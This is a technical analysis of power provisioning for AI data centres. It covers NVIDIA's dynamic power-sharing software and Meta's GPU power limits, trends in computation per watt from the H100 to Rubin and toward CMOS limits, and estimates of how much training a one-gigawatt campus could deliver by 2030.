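NVIDIA's published results are for inference. Running the model Kimi-K2.5 on GB200 racks, NVIDIA reduced the power reserved for each rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts without losing throughput, so 39% more racks would fit in the same power budget. With DeepSeek-R1 on Vera Rubin, it cut the reserved power from 136 to 101 kilowatts per rack, which would allow 35% more racks.

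The starting point for Rubin, a reservation of 136 kilowatts, is surprisingly low. At the lower power setting, the 72 GPUs alone would need 130 kilowatts, and the whole rack is rated at 180 to 227 kilowatts. The reservation must therefore either be based on GPUs drawing well below 1,800 watts each or leave out much of the other equipment. Either way, the 35% gain is not measured against the rack's full rated power, and adding it to the gain from choosing Max-Q could count some of the same savings twice.

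NVIDIA's pilot procedure lets operators test the idea on their own GB200 or GB300 racks. They first run an inference service on three racks without power management, then run it on four racks within the same total power budget, which is 405 kilowatts for GB300s. The software starts with an average allocation of 75% of Max-P and shifts power between GPUs according to demand. Each run lasts at least an hour, including at least 30 minutes of steady operation.

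The comparison doesn't show how much shifting power between racks contributes, because running four racks at lower average power would raise output even with fixed limits. In Meta's simulations of training, a GB200 limited to 900 watts, or 75% of its maximum, kept 88% of its speed. Four racks at 88% speed would do 17% more work than three at full speed, even with no power shifted between them. NVIDIA acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the two effects. Another run on four racks, each with a fixed limit of 75%, could separate them.

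The instructions also treat 40% more computing capacity only as a starting point for experiments. They require a representative inference service and exclude training.

### Why training has less power to share

Moving power between racks helps when different racks need it at different times. If an operator reserves enough for the average load plus three standard deviations, the allocation per rack is roughly:

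- independent racks: average + 3 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of racks)
- racks in step: average + 3 × standard deviation

Suppose 100 racks each draw 100 kilowatts on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If their loads are independent, shared capacity set three standard deviations above the mean total load comes to 103 kilowatts per rack, which is 27 less than if each rack had its own. If the loads rise and fall together, it comes to 130 kilowatts per rack and pooling saves nothing.

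In ordinary cloud data centres, power use varies almost independently from rack to rack. According to *EasyRider*, these data centres run millions of small jobs, and their scheduling software staggers the start times. In a large training run, the GPUs work in step, so when one rack in the job has power to spare, the others usually do too.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that operators could exceed their nominal capacity by only about 3% with training, but by about 21% with inference. *Lit Silicon* (2025) likewise describes these opportunities as abundant for inference and more limited for training, which uses nearly all of its provisioned power.

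Ardestani and colleagues found that power peaks during training differed by milliseconds between racks, even when one job ran on all of them. Circuit breakers also respond to how long an overload lasts. One of Meta's smaller distribution panels can tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes, so operators don't have to plan for every brief spike.

Moving power within a training job can also slow it down. If an operator needs to take 100 kilowatts from a job on 1,000 GPUs, lowering each GPU's power limit by 100 watts slows them all slightly. Taking 200 watts from half of them slows that half much more, and the other half has to wait for it. Giving one rack extra power doesn't speed up the job unless that rack was slowing down the others.

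Training could make better use of power that becomes available to the whole site at once. In cool weather, for example, an operator could raise every GPU's power limit by using power that the cooling system doesn't need. NVIDIA's software can account for such seasonal changes. At the site with the 140-megawatt connection, using the spare cooling power would make up to 25 megawatts available for most of the year, minus the power used by extra cooling and lost in delivery.

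Batteries or capacitors could make usable some of the power left idle when consumption falls below its peak within each training step. NVIDIA argues that in-rack storage lets operators provision closer to average consumption than to the peak, although the capacitors in a Vera Rubin rack are too small to smooth the longer cycles completely. Meta instead smooths the load on its GB200s by running meaningless arithmetic in the gaps, which can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. This protects the grid but consumes power that another rack might have used.

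A site with 40,000 Rubins might therefore do little more training than one with 31,900, the number that static provisioning allows at Max-Q. The 31,900 GPUs would have 1,800 watts each, while the 40,000 would average between 1,220 and 1,440. If Rubins slowed with reduced power at the median rate for mixture-of-experts pretraining on H200s, the larger site would do between 3% less and 8% more training with 25% more GPUs. H200s are only a rough guide to Rubin, but the gain would have to be much larger to justify buying the extra GPUs unless power were extremely scarce.

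In its planning advice, NVIDIA says that sites that do a lot of training may have to start with fewer racks and add more as their work shifts towards inference. It also recommends building the space, cooling, power distribution and network for the full number of racks from the beginning. An operator that intends to keep training would then be paying for rack positions it might never fill.

### What Meta recovered

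Meta's cluster provides the best evidence on training because its engineers planned the power for pretraining, their most demanding workload. Their first decision was how many GPUs to install. The total training speed is the number of GPUs multiplied by the speed of each, and a lower power limit raises the first while reducing the second. They simulated the trade-off for several limits:

| Power limit per GPU | Speed of each GPU | GPUs in the same budget | Total training speed |
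|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 W | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 900 W | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.06 |

The number of GPUs is the total speed divided by the speed of each GPU. This number rises more slowly than the power limit falls, because each additional GPU also needs its share of CPUs, switches and network equipment. Below about 1,000 watts, the loss of speed in each GPU outweighs the benefit of adding more.

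Meta planned for 960 watts per GPU, which would have allowed 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000. It installed only about 83,000, partly because its network switches had a limited number of connections. Ardestani and colleagues put the gain in total training speed at about 10%.

Once the cluster was running, Meta measured that racks drew less power than planned and raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which added about 2%. Dimmer, Meta's software for adjusting limits during operation, added about another 2%. It averages power over seven seconds, and when a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its limit, it gradually lowers the limits of the connected GPUs. Dimmer protects the largest jobs first, since slowing even one GPU can hold back thousands of others. If a server loses contact with the controller, the server returns to a safe fixed limit.

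The three gains compound to about 14%, more than two-thirds of which comes from the original choice of a fixed limit. Dimmer's 2% is close to the 3% of spare capacity that the earlier study found in training, but the two figures measure different things.

Dimmer's gain is small partly because the unused power is spread unevenly. Meta estimates that differences between switchboards leave 5% to 10% of the power stranded. The average switchboard has about 160 kilowatts to spare, or 100 watts per GPU, but 13% of switchboards have less than 50 kilowatts. A job that spans the whole cluster needs the same power limit everywhere, so the fullest switchboards determine how high that limit can be. Meta can move some supporting equipment to other switchboards, but moving the GPU racks would require re-laying much of the optical fibre. A new site could avoid some of this unevenness by balancing its racks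 across switchboards before installing them.

### Field results since August 2026

Dynamic Power Software was still a developer preview when NVIDIA described MaxLPS in detail in August 2026. In October, NVIDIA still labelled it a developer preview in its documentation and warned against using it in production except in authorised collaborations.

Eight cloud companies, including CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, were nevertheless deploying components of DSX, the product family that includes MaxLPS, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA DSX gives infrastructure builders a full-stack platform for AI factories*. Gibson (2026) reported in October, in *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform*, that Google Cloud was among the companies planning to adopt it. Neither article shows how much power the software recovers.

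According to IT之家's *英伟达展示DSX MaxLPS技术，AI工厂每兆瓦token吞吐量最高提升40%* (2026), which summarises a report by Wccftech, Lambda ran 19 servers within a power budget meant for 16 at full power. Lambda measured a 24% rise in output, from about 4 million to 5 million tokens per second, and a 23% rise in performance per watt.

The result supports MaxLPS for inference, but the cluster was small and the gain was well short of 40%. Lambda got 24% more tokens from 19% more servers, so each server must have produced about 4% more despite having less power on average, which is slightly odd. Better workload settings or a baseline that wasn't running at its best could explain this, and in either case moving power between servers would account for less than the 24% gain.

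For training, a useful test would be to run the same large job twice on the extra racks, first with the same fixed limit on every GPU and then with NVIDIA's software adjusting the limits. Meta's results suggest that the fixed limit alone would provide most of the benefit.

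## How fast computation per watt has improved

Published estimates of the growth in AI hardware's computation per watt range from 26% to 40% a year. From the H100 to Rubin, growth was between 5% and 93% a year, depending mainly on the number format. For 2026 to 2030, 25% a year seems the most likely rate, with 10% and 40% as low and high cases. The physical limits of silicon chips are too far off to matter by 2030, but developers have already used up most of the gain from number formats with fewer bits.

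### Published growth rates

In its 2023 study of machine-learning hardware, Epoch AI found that computation per watt doubled every 3.0 years, growing 26% a year. The trend covers 43 chips from 2010 to 2023 in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) without Tensor Cores, so it leaves out much of the improvement in recent chips' AI performance. An H100's Tensor Cores provide a 15-fold speed-up. With that included, a developer who moved from FP32 in 2010 to 16-bit arithmetic in 2023 would have seen computation per watt grow about 55% a year.

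Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) tracks only the leading chips' efficiency in 16-bit Tensor Core arithmetic. The most efficient at the time were Meta's in-house accelerator, MTIA, at up to 2.1 teraFLOP/s per watt, and the H100 at 1.4. At 40% growth a year, the record would have reached about 4.1 in late 2026. Rubin reaches 2.2 at its lower power setting, so NVIDIA has fallen well behind this trend in 16-bit arithmetic.

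The third estimate is for whole AI supercomputers, including their cooling and electrical losses. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. For each, they divided peak 16-bit FLOP/s by the data centre's power requirement, using reported power where they could find it and an estimate otherwise. This ratio rose 1.34-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43).

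Most of that growth came from new chips. Pilz and colleagues assumed that PUE followed industry averages, and its improvement contributed less than 5% a year. Their power estimates also assume a fixed ratio between chip power and the power of other IT equipment, so they don't reflect any savings in the rest of the server. The data end before Blackwell made up much of the world's capacity, so the trend mostly reflects the move from NVIDIA's V100 to the A100 and then the H100.

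There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, still puts the improvement in hardware at roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, tracks chip performance per dollar but not per watt.

| Estimate | Sample | Format | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 machine-learning chips | FP32 | 26% |
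| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading chips | 16-bit | 40% |
| Pilz and colleagues | 57 leading supercomputers | 16-bit | 34% |

### The rate from Hopper to Rubin

The annual growth between two chips is:

annual growth = (later FLOP per joule ÷ earlier FLOP per joule)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

Computation per watt in BF16 rose by a factor of 1.57 from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, at Rubin's lower power setting. The fourth root of 1.57 is 1.12, so the growth was 12% a year. The same calculation for other formats gives very different results:

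| Format on the H100 and on Rubin | Rubin at 1,800 W | Rubin at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 on both | 12% | 5% |
| FP8 on both | 36% | 28% |
| FP8, then NVFP4 | 62% | 52% |
| BF16, then NVFP4 | 93% | 81% |

The top row is the fairest comparison with the two 16-bit estimates, and it is far below both. The bottom row describes a developer who trained entirely in BF16 on H100s and now trains entirely in NVFP4. Few developers have done this, since most frontier runs already use FP8, and 4-bit runs keep some layers in a higher-precision format.

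One way to compare chips across formats is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits in each number format, as Epoch AI does when it estimates chip performance per dollar. The H100 scores the same in BF16 as in FP8, and Rubin scores the same in FP8 as in NVFP4. Growth per watt on this measure is therefore 36% a year at the lower power setting, the same as in FP8. The adjustment removes the gain from shortening the numbers, but it still includes the gain from the silicon that NVIDIA added for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

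The rate of improvement depends nearly as much on which chips are compared as on the number format. From the H100 to the B200 in an eight-GPU server, BF16 computation per watt grew by 26% a year over two years. From the H100 to the B300 in a GB300, it grew by 8% a year over three years.

Performance per dollar has improved just as unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew by an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, but by only 6% a year until mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Because there have been so few generations, the measured growth rate can change a lot if the period begins or ends just before a new generation.

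The trend also depends on which chips are included. A trend through each year's most efficient chip can move from one company's design to another's, so it can rise faster than any one company's chips improve. Following one company avoids this, but the trend then reflects that company's priorities. For example, NVIDIA chose to use Rubin's extra silicon for short number formats and much of the gain from its better manufacturing process for a faster clock.

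### Google's chips over eight years

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are a useful comparison because one company has designed five generations of them for training. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that peak computation per rated watt rose 29.3-fold from 2017 to 2025, or 53% a year. The 2017 figure is for BF16 and the 2025 figure is for FP8, which is twice as fast as BF16 on Ironwood, the newest of the five. The gain in BF16 alone is 14.7-fold, or 40% a year.

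Computation per watt also rose unevenly across Google's TPUs, by only 6% from TPU v4 in 2021 to v5p in 2023 and then by a factor of 5.6 to Ironwood in 2025, or 2.8 in BF16. Google's recent BF16 gain is much larger than NVIDIA's, so the slow growth from Hopper to Rubin wasn't inevitable. But Google may partly have been catching up, since v5p had improved so little on v4.

Jouppi and colleagues also calculate operational carbon emissions per useful FLOP from measured performance and power. Without credits for clean energy purchases, emissions fell from 793 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10¹⁸ FLOP for v4 to 712 for v5p and 195 for Ironwood. If Google used the same emissions factor for all three chips, achieved FLOP per joule rose 3.7-fold from v5p to Ironwood, about two-thirds of the 5.6-fold rated gain. Over the four years from v4 to Ironwood, it rose 42% a year, compared with 56% for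 rated FLOP per joule.

### Checking the rates against whole sites

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. It also finds that the record for IT power at one site has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth of about 1.4-fold a year in computation per watt.

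That matches the 2024 estimate for leading chips, but the two figures use different number formats. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's 8-bit rate, so a site's count does not change when a developer switches from BF16 to FP8, or from FP8 to NVFP4. A chip designer can still raise the count by devoting more silicon to 8-bit arithmetic, as NVIDIA did with Rubin.

Pilz and colleagues count H100-equivalents slightly differently. They take each chip's rate in the shortest format it supports, down to 8 bits, and divide it by the H100's 8-bit rate. When chips with 8-bit arithmetic replace chips without it, the total therefore rises partly because the format changed. This doesn't affect their 1.34-fold rate, which uses 16-bit arithmetic throughout.

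The 1.4-fold result is weak evidence because the compute trend rests on ten observations over less than two years. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to reflect errors in each estimate, compute growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. If power grew 2.3-fold a year, computation per watt could have done anything from staying flat to more than doubling each year.

Epoch AI also derives most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of the chips their owners probably use, so dividing capacity by power mostly recovers the assumed chip efficiency. The xAI sites are partial exceptions because the company disclosed the types and numbers of chips.

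| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion, August 2024 | 80,000 | 237 MW | 340 |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 720 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, late 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 790 |
| Meta Prometheus, late 2026 | 770,000 | 676 MW | 1,140 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, late 2026 | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1,210 |
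| Stargate Abilene, late 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,240 |

The late-2026 figures come from Epoch AI's list of the largest sites. New Carlisle is much less efficient than the others on this measure because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips instead of NVIDIA's. It has held the compute record several times, so the trend across record-holding sites reflects changes of supplier as well as improvements in chips.

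H100-equivalents per megawatt grew about 75% a year from Papillion to Colossus 2. Measured from Colossus 1, which xAI filled with H100s and H200s, the growth was about 34% a year. The 34% figure is more useful because Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 have the same owner and both use NVIDIA chips.

Even for Colossus 2, the power is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 946 megawatts instead of 1,246, which would imply 1,560 H100-equivalents per megawatt. That is more than a Blackwell campus should reach at full rated power, so 1,246 megawatts probably fits the compute estimate better. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

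### An H100 campus and a GB200 campus

Specifications avoid the circularity. For H100 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the GPU's rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server. The corresponding factor for the GB200 is 1.53. Adding the same 14% for other IT equipment to both gives:

- H100: 700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 = 1.45 kW of IT power for 1 H100-equivalent, or about 690 per megawatt
- GB200: 1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 = 2.09 kW for 2.53 H100-equivalents, or about 1,210 per megawatt

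The GB200 campus has 1.75 times as much computing capacity per megawatt, an improvement of 32% a year over the two years between the chips' launches. The GPU accounts for a factor of 1.47, and the remaining factor of 1.19 comes from the rest of the server, which uses less power relative to the GPU.

Rubin racks are rated at 180 kilowatts at the lower power setting and 227 at the higher one, which gives about 3,100 and 2,460 H100-equivalents per megawatt, respectively. Computation per watt therefore grows 37% to 46% a year from the H100 campus to Rubin, up to ten percentage points more than for the chips alone. Using BF16 rates instead of FP8 rates lowers this growth to between 13% and 20% a year.

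All these figures are per megawatt of IT power. To estimate total site power, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence. Two campuses with the same chips could therefore differ by about 17% in computation per watt of site power.

### How far away the physical limits are

Almost all digital chips use CMOS, a way of building circuits from pairs of complementary transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most arithmetic that such a chip could do per joule. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

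energy per FLOP = switches × energy per switch + wires × capacitance per metre × length × voltage²

Physics sets a minimum for the energy per switch. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A circuit needs at least ten times that much energy to work reliably, because random thermal motion would otherwise flip its bits.

To estimate the number of switches, Ho and colleagues started with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in each operation. That gives a minimum of 30 switches. They allowed up to 3,000 because a real chip also needs control circuits. They assumed one wire for each switch.

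| Quantity | Current chips | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 30–50 attojoules | 0.03–1 attojoule |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 200 picofarads | 20–200 picofarads |
| Wire length per switch | about 240 nanometres | 12.5–190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.7–1 volt | 0.1–0.6 volts |

The current energy per switch comes from Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*. They put the practical minimum for reliable digital logic at about 0.4 attojoules (0.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), roughly a hundredth of the current value and within the range that Ho and colleagues assumed.

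Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the efficiency each time. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. They converted this to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule by assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. This is 207 times the H100's rated efficiency.

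Rubin's BF16 efficiency at its lower power setting could rise about 130-fold before reaching that limit. In NVFP4, Rubin does 1.94 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which could rise about 240-fold. The gap is larger in NVFP4 because the square rule predicts a 16-fold efficiency gain from 16 to 4 bits, but Rubin gains only 8.75-fold.

At 40% a year, computation per watt would take 16 years to improve by a factor of 240. Even if the true limit is a fifth of the central estimate, reaching it would take more than 11 years. Rubin has already practically reached the limit implied by the most pessimistic assumptions about wires, about 2 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, so those assumptions are probably too pessimistic.

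The central estimate could be too high or too low. Multiplying NVFP4 numbers involves significands of only two bits, which takes fewer transistors than multiplying 4-bit integers. But a training chip also has to add the products in a longer format and fetch data from memory, and the calculation largely omits both.

A physical limit also doesn't show how quickly manufacturers can approach it. According to Ho and colleagues, the industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, wire capacitance per metre would stay the same, and the supply voltage would fall to about 0.6 volts. If wire length shrinks in proportion to gate spacing and the voltage starts at 0.7 volts, the energy needed to charge each wire would fall by 42% in 15 years, raising efficiency by less than 4% a year.

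### Which gains can continue to 2030

Manufacturing is the most dependable source of improvement, and its gains have been larger than that roadmap suggests. Mamaluy and colleagues note that voltage has effectively stopped falling, but smaller transistors still have less capacitance, so each generation uses less energy per switch. The average energy per transistor in each clock cycle fell by 26% from the GB200 to Rubin at its lower power setting, which allows 1.35 times as much switching per joule.

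One more gain of that size by 2030 would add 8% a year, and two would add 16%. NVIDIA could lose much of this improvement by raising clock speeds again.

Further gains from shorter number formats will be much smaller. A 4-bit number has only one fraction bit, and Kumar and colleagues' scaling laws are evidence against training in fewer than 4 bits. Developers who still train in FP8 can gain once more by moving to NVFP4. On Rubin, the gain would be about 1.5-fold if both the FP8 and NVFP4 runs kept a tenth of their operations in BF16, or 1.8-fold if the FP8 run was entirely in FP8 and the NVFP4 run kept a tenth of its operations in FP8.

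NVIDIA also has less chip area left to reassign to low-precision units, because it already cut back the hardware for other number formats in the B300 and widened only the low-precision units in Rubin. Widening those units again would require more transistors and the power to run them.

Better packaging can reduce the energy needed to move data. Ho and colleagues list 1 to 10 picojoules for sending a bit off a chip, compared with 0.6 for sending it across the chip. At the 3 picojoules per bit assumed earlier, Rubin's memory could draw 530 of its 1,800 watts at full bandwidth. Halving the energy per bit would then raise computation per watt by about 17%. The gain would be smaller in training, which doesn't use the full memory bandwidth all the time.

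Optical links would save power mainly outside the chip. At Rubin's lower setting, servers and networks use about 1.58 watts in total for each watt used by the GPUs. Cutting the extra 0.58 watts by a quarter, through optics built into the switches and other improvements, would raise computation per watt by about 10%. Removing all the equipment outside the racks would raise it by only 14%.

Google's TPU systems use optical switches, in which small mirrors redirect light between racks, so operators can route around failed machines without rewiring. Jouppi and colleagues credit these switches with making large training jobs more reliable and easier to schedule. The switches increase the useful work a site does but don't change its peak computation per watt.

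Cooling also has limited room for improvement. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that the big AI labs have already taken the largest facility-level savings because they started in modern data centres. He expects future gains to come from accelerators, software, scheduling and better use of the hardware.

Mamaluy and colleagues hope for much larger improvements from analogue circuits, which could replace the thousands of switches in a digital multiply-and-add with a few transfers of charge. They cite a US Department of Energy goal of a 100-fold improvement in a decade, or 58% a year. They propose simulations for designing such hardware, which gives little reason to expect large analogue training systems by 2030.

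Their comparison with current chips also exaggerates the potential gain for AI. They say accelerators use 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for the whole system, and they aim for 0.001 to 0.1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run used about 2.6 picojoules per useful BF16 operation, counting the whole servers. Rubin uses about 0.05 picojoules per operation at its peak rate in NVFP4, or 0.09 with the rest of the site at a PUE of 1.1, so on rated figures it is already within the target range.

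### Slow, middle and fast rates

The three rates below are for peak computation per watt of IT power, starting from Rubin at its lower power setting in 2026. They leave out changes in PUE and utilisation.

| Case | Annual growth | Total gain by 2030 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 1.5 times | One manufacturing gain, small savings elsewhere |
| Middle | 25% | 2.4 times | Two manufacturing gains, better packaging and networks |
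| Fast | 40% | 3.8 times | The middle case plus a move from FP8 to NVFP4 |

In the slow case, computation per watt improves about 1.5-fold, from one manufacturing gain of 1.35-fold and another 10% from servers and networks. This is close to NVIDIA's past improvement in BF16. The slow case could happen if new manufacturing processes arrive late or if NVIDIA again uses most of their benefit to raise clock speeds.

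In the middle case, two manufacturing gains multiply to 1.82. Further gains of 17% from packaging and 10% from servers and networks bring the combined improvement to a factor of 2.3, or 24% a year. This rate is close to the long-run trend in FP32, which didn't depend on shorter formats. The packaging gain is optimistic, but the estimate leaves out improvements in circuit design. Buyers short of power have a strong reason to demand efficient chips, and Jouppi and colleagues report that performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar.

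The fast case multiplies the middle case's 2.3 by another 1.5 to 1.8 for the change of number format, which gives 3.5 to 4.3. Its rate of 40% matches the trend for leading chips, Google's BF16 record and the growth at record-breaking sites. But a developer who already trains in NVFP4 can't gain from that change again and would need large improvements in circuit design to reach the same rate.

Computation per watt is unlikely to grow smoothly in any of these cases. A campus that installs Rubins in 2026 and keeps them until 2030 gets no improvement during those years.

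## How much training a fixed campus could deliver by 2030

A campus with one gigawatt of site power, filled with Rubins in 2026, could do about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of FP8 training in 100 days. With the newest chips of 2030, it could do between 2.3 × 10²⁸ and 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time. The best-known forecast for the largest training run of 2030 is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take 3.4 to 8.8 gigawatts for 100 days with those chips. No single campus now under construction is known to be that large, so a developer would have to train for longer or link several sites.

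### One gigawatt for 100 days

The calculation uses a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's default for companies such as Google and Amazon, so the campus has 833 megawatts of IT power. It assumes 35% utilisation, the middle of the typical 30% to 40% range in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) that draws on Epoch AI's data. *Scaling Intelligence* also reports that many recent frontier runs lasted close to 100 days.

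For H100s training in BF16, the steps are:

1. Site power per GPU = 700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.2 = 1,743 W
2. Number of GPUs = 1,000,000,000 W ÷ 1,743 W ≈ 574,000
3. Campus peak = 574,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s
4. Useful speed = 5.7 × 10²⁰ × 0.35 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s
5. Training FLOP = 2.0 × 10²⁰ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷

The three factors in the first step cover the rest of the server, other IT equipment, and cooling and losses. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, gives nearly the same site power for an H100, 1,700 watts.

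For Rubin, the rack's power rating is a better starting point than the chip's. At the lower power setting, a rack takes 2,500 watts per GPU, which becomes 2,500 × 1.14 × 1.2 = 3,420 watts of site power per GPU. The campus then holds about 292,000 GPUs in roughly 4,060 racks.

| Accelerators on 1 GW | Format | Campus peak, FLOP/s | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 574,000 H100s | BF16 | 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
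| 574,000 H100s | FP8 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 292,000 Rubins | BF16 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 292,000 Rubins | FP8 | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 292,000 Rubins | NVFP4 | 1.0 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 400,000 Rubins (NVIDIA's count) | FP8 | 7.0 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 400,000 Rubins (NVIDIA's count) | NVFP4 | 1.4 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10²⁸ |

If each Rubin GPU, including overhead, needed 2.44 times its rated power, as Epoch AI estimates for the GB200, the FP8 total would fall from 1.5 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10²⁸ and the BF16 total from 3.5 × 10²⁷ to 2.8 × 10²⁷.

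The NVFP4 rows assume that every operation runs in 4 bits, which no large training run has done. With a tenth of the operations in BF16, the 292,000 Rubins would do 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An FP8 run with the same share in BF16 would do 1.2 × 10²⁸. The all-FP8 figure of 1.5 × 10²⁸ falls between these two more realistic cases, so it is a reasonable base for the remaining calculations.

At NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, the campus would hold 400,000 Rubins, but they couldn't all run at rated power. If they slowed down as much as power-limited H200s do, they would do 1.6 × 10²⁸ to 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in FP8, or 14% to 23% less than the table shows.

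### The same gigawatt in 2030

Computation per watt could grow by 10%, 25% or 40% a year from 2026, the three rates that follow from past trends and the remaining sources of improvement. Over four years:

- slow: 1.55 × 10²⁸ × 1.10⁴ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP
- middle: 1.55 × 10²⁸ × 1.25⁴ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP
- fast: 1.55 × 10²⁸ × 1.40⁴ ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The fast case includes a move from FP8 to NVFP4, so it isn't strictly an FP8 result. All three cases assume the operator fills the whole campus with 2030 chips.

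Power is still the tightest limit at this scale. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that chip production would allow training runs of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030, and that training data would allow at least 6 × 10²⁸. The time signals take to pass through a model's layers in sequence during each training step also limits the size of a run. Epoch AI puts that limit at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more.

### Which inputs matter most

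The table starts from the middle case for 2030, 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and changes one input at a time. It assumes that 2030 chips have the same speed ratios between formats as Rubin.

| Input | Base value | Range | Training FLOP | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 25% | 10% to 40% | 2.3–5.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 |
| Number format | all FP8 | FP8 with 10% BF16, to NVFP4 with 10% FP8 | 2.8–6.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.4 |
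| Run length | 100 days | 90 to 200 days | 3.4–7.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 20% to 40% | 2.2–4.3 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 |
| Peak PUE | 1.2 | 1.4 to 1.1 | 3.2–4.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 |

Four of the five inputs change the result by a similar factor. Overhead matters much less, since even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would add only 20%. The range excludes training entirely in BF16, which few frontier developers still do. Including it would make the number format matter most, because it would cut the total to 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

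The utilisation range extends further down than up because Rubin's early results are weak. In NVIDIA's MLPerf submission, Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 1.9 times as fast as the GB300, although its FP8 peak is 3.5 times as high. If GB300s reach 35% of their FP8 peak, Rubins would reach only about 19%, and the 2026 campus would do 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10²⁸. Better software, the only improvement in the table that needs neither new chips nor more time, will probably close some of this gap.

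Training run length is the easiest input for a developer to change. EPRI expects the longest runs to grow by 10% to 20% a year, and growth of 15% a year would bring them to about 200 days by 2030. Among recent large models, Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run, at 180 days. Run lengths have grown faster in the past than EPRI expects, but competition discourages very long runs because a rival can start later with better methods and finish at the same time.

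A short calculation shows where that limit lies. EPRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Suppose a developer fixes its methods at the start of a run of *T* years that must end on a certain date. Compared with methods available at that date, the run is worth:

value of the run ∝ T × 3^(−T)

This is highest when T = 1 ÷ ln 3 = 0.91 years, or about 11 months. A longer run does more arithmetic, but it starts so much earlier that its outdated methods cancel the gain. An earlier analysis that EPRI cites gives 14 to 15 months. On a fixed campus, the limit is less strict if the developer can improve its methods during the run.

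With all five inputs at their low values, the campus would do 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030. The high values for efficiency growth and number format overlap, because growth of 40% a year already includes the move to NVFP4. Counting that move once and setting everything else high gives 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still short of 2 × 10²⁹.

### Refitting a quarter of the site each year

If the operator keeps its 2026 Rubins instead of installing newer chips, the campus will still do 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP per 100 days in 2030, unless utilisation improves.

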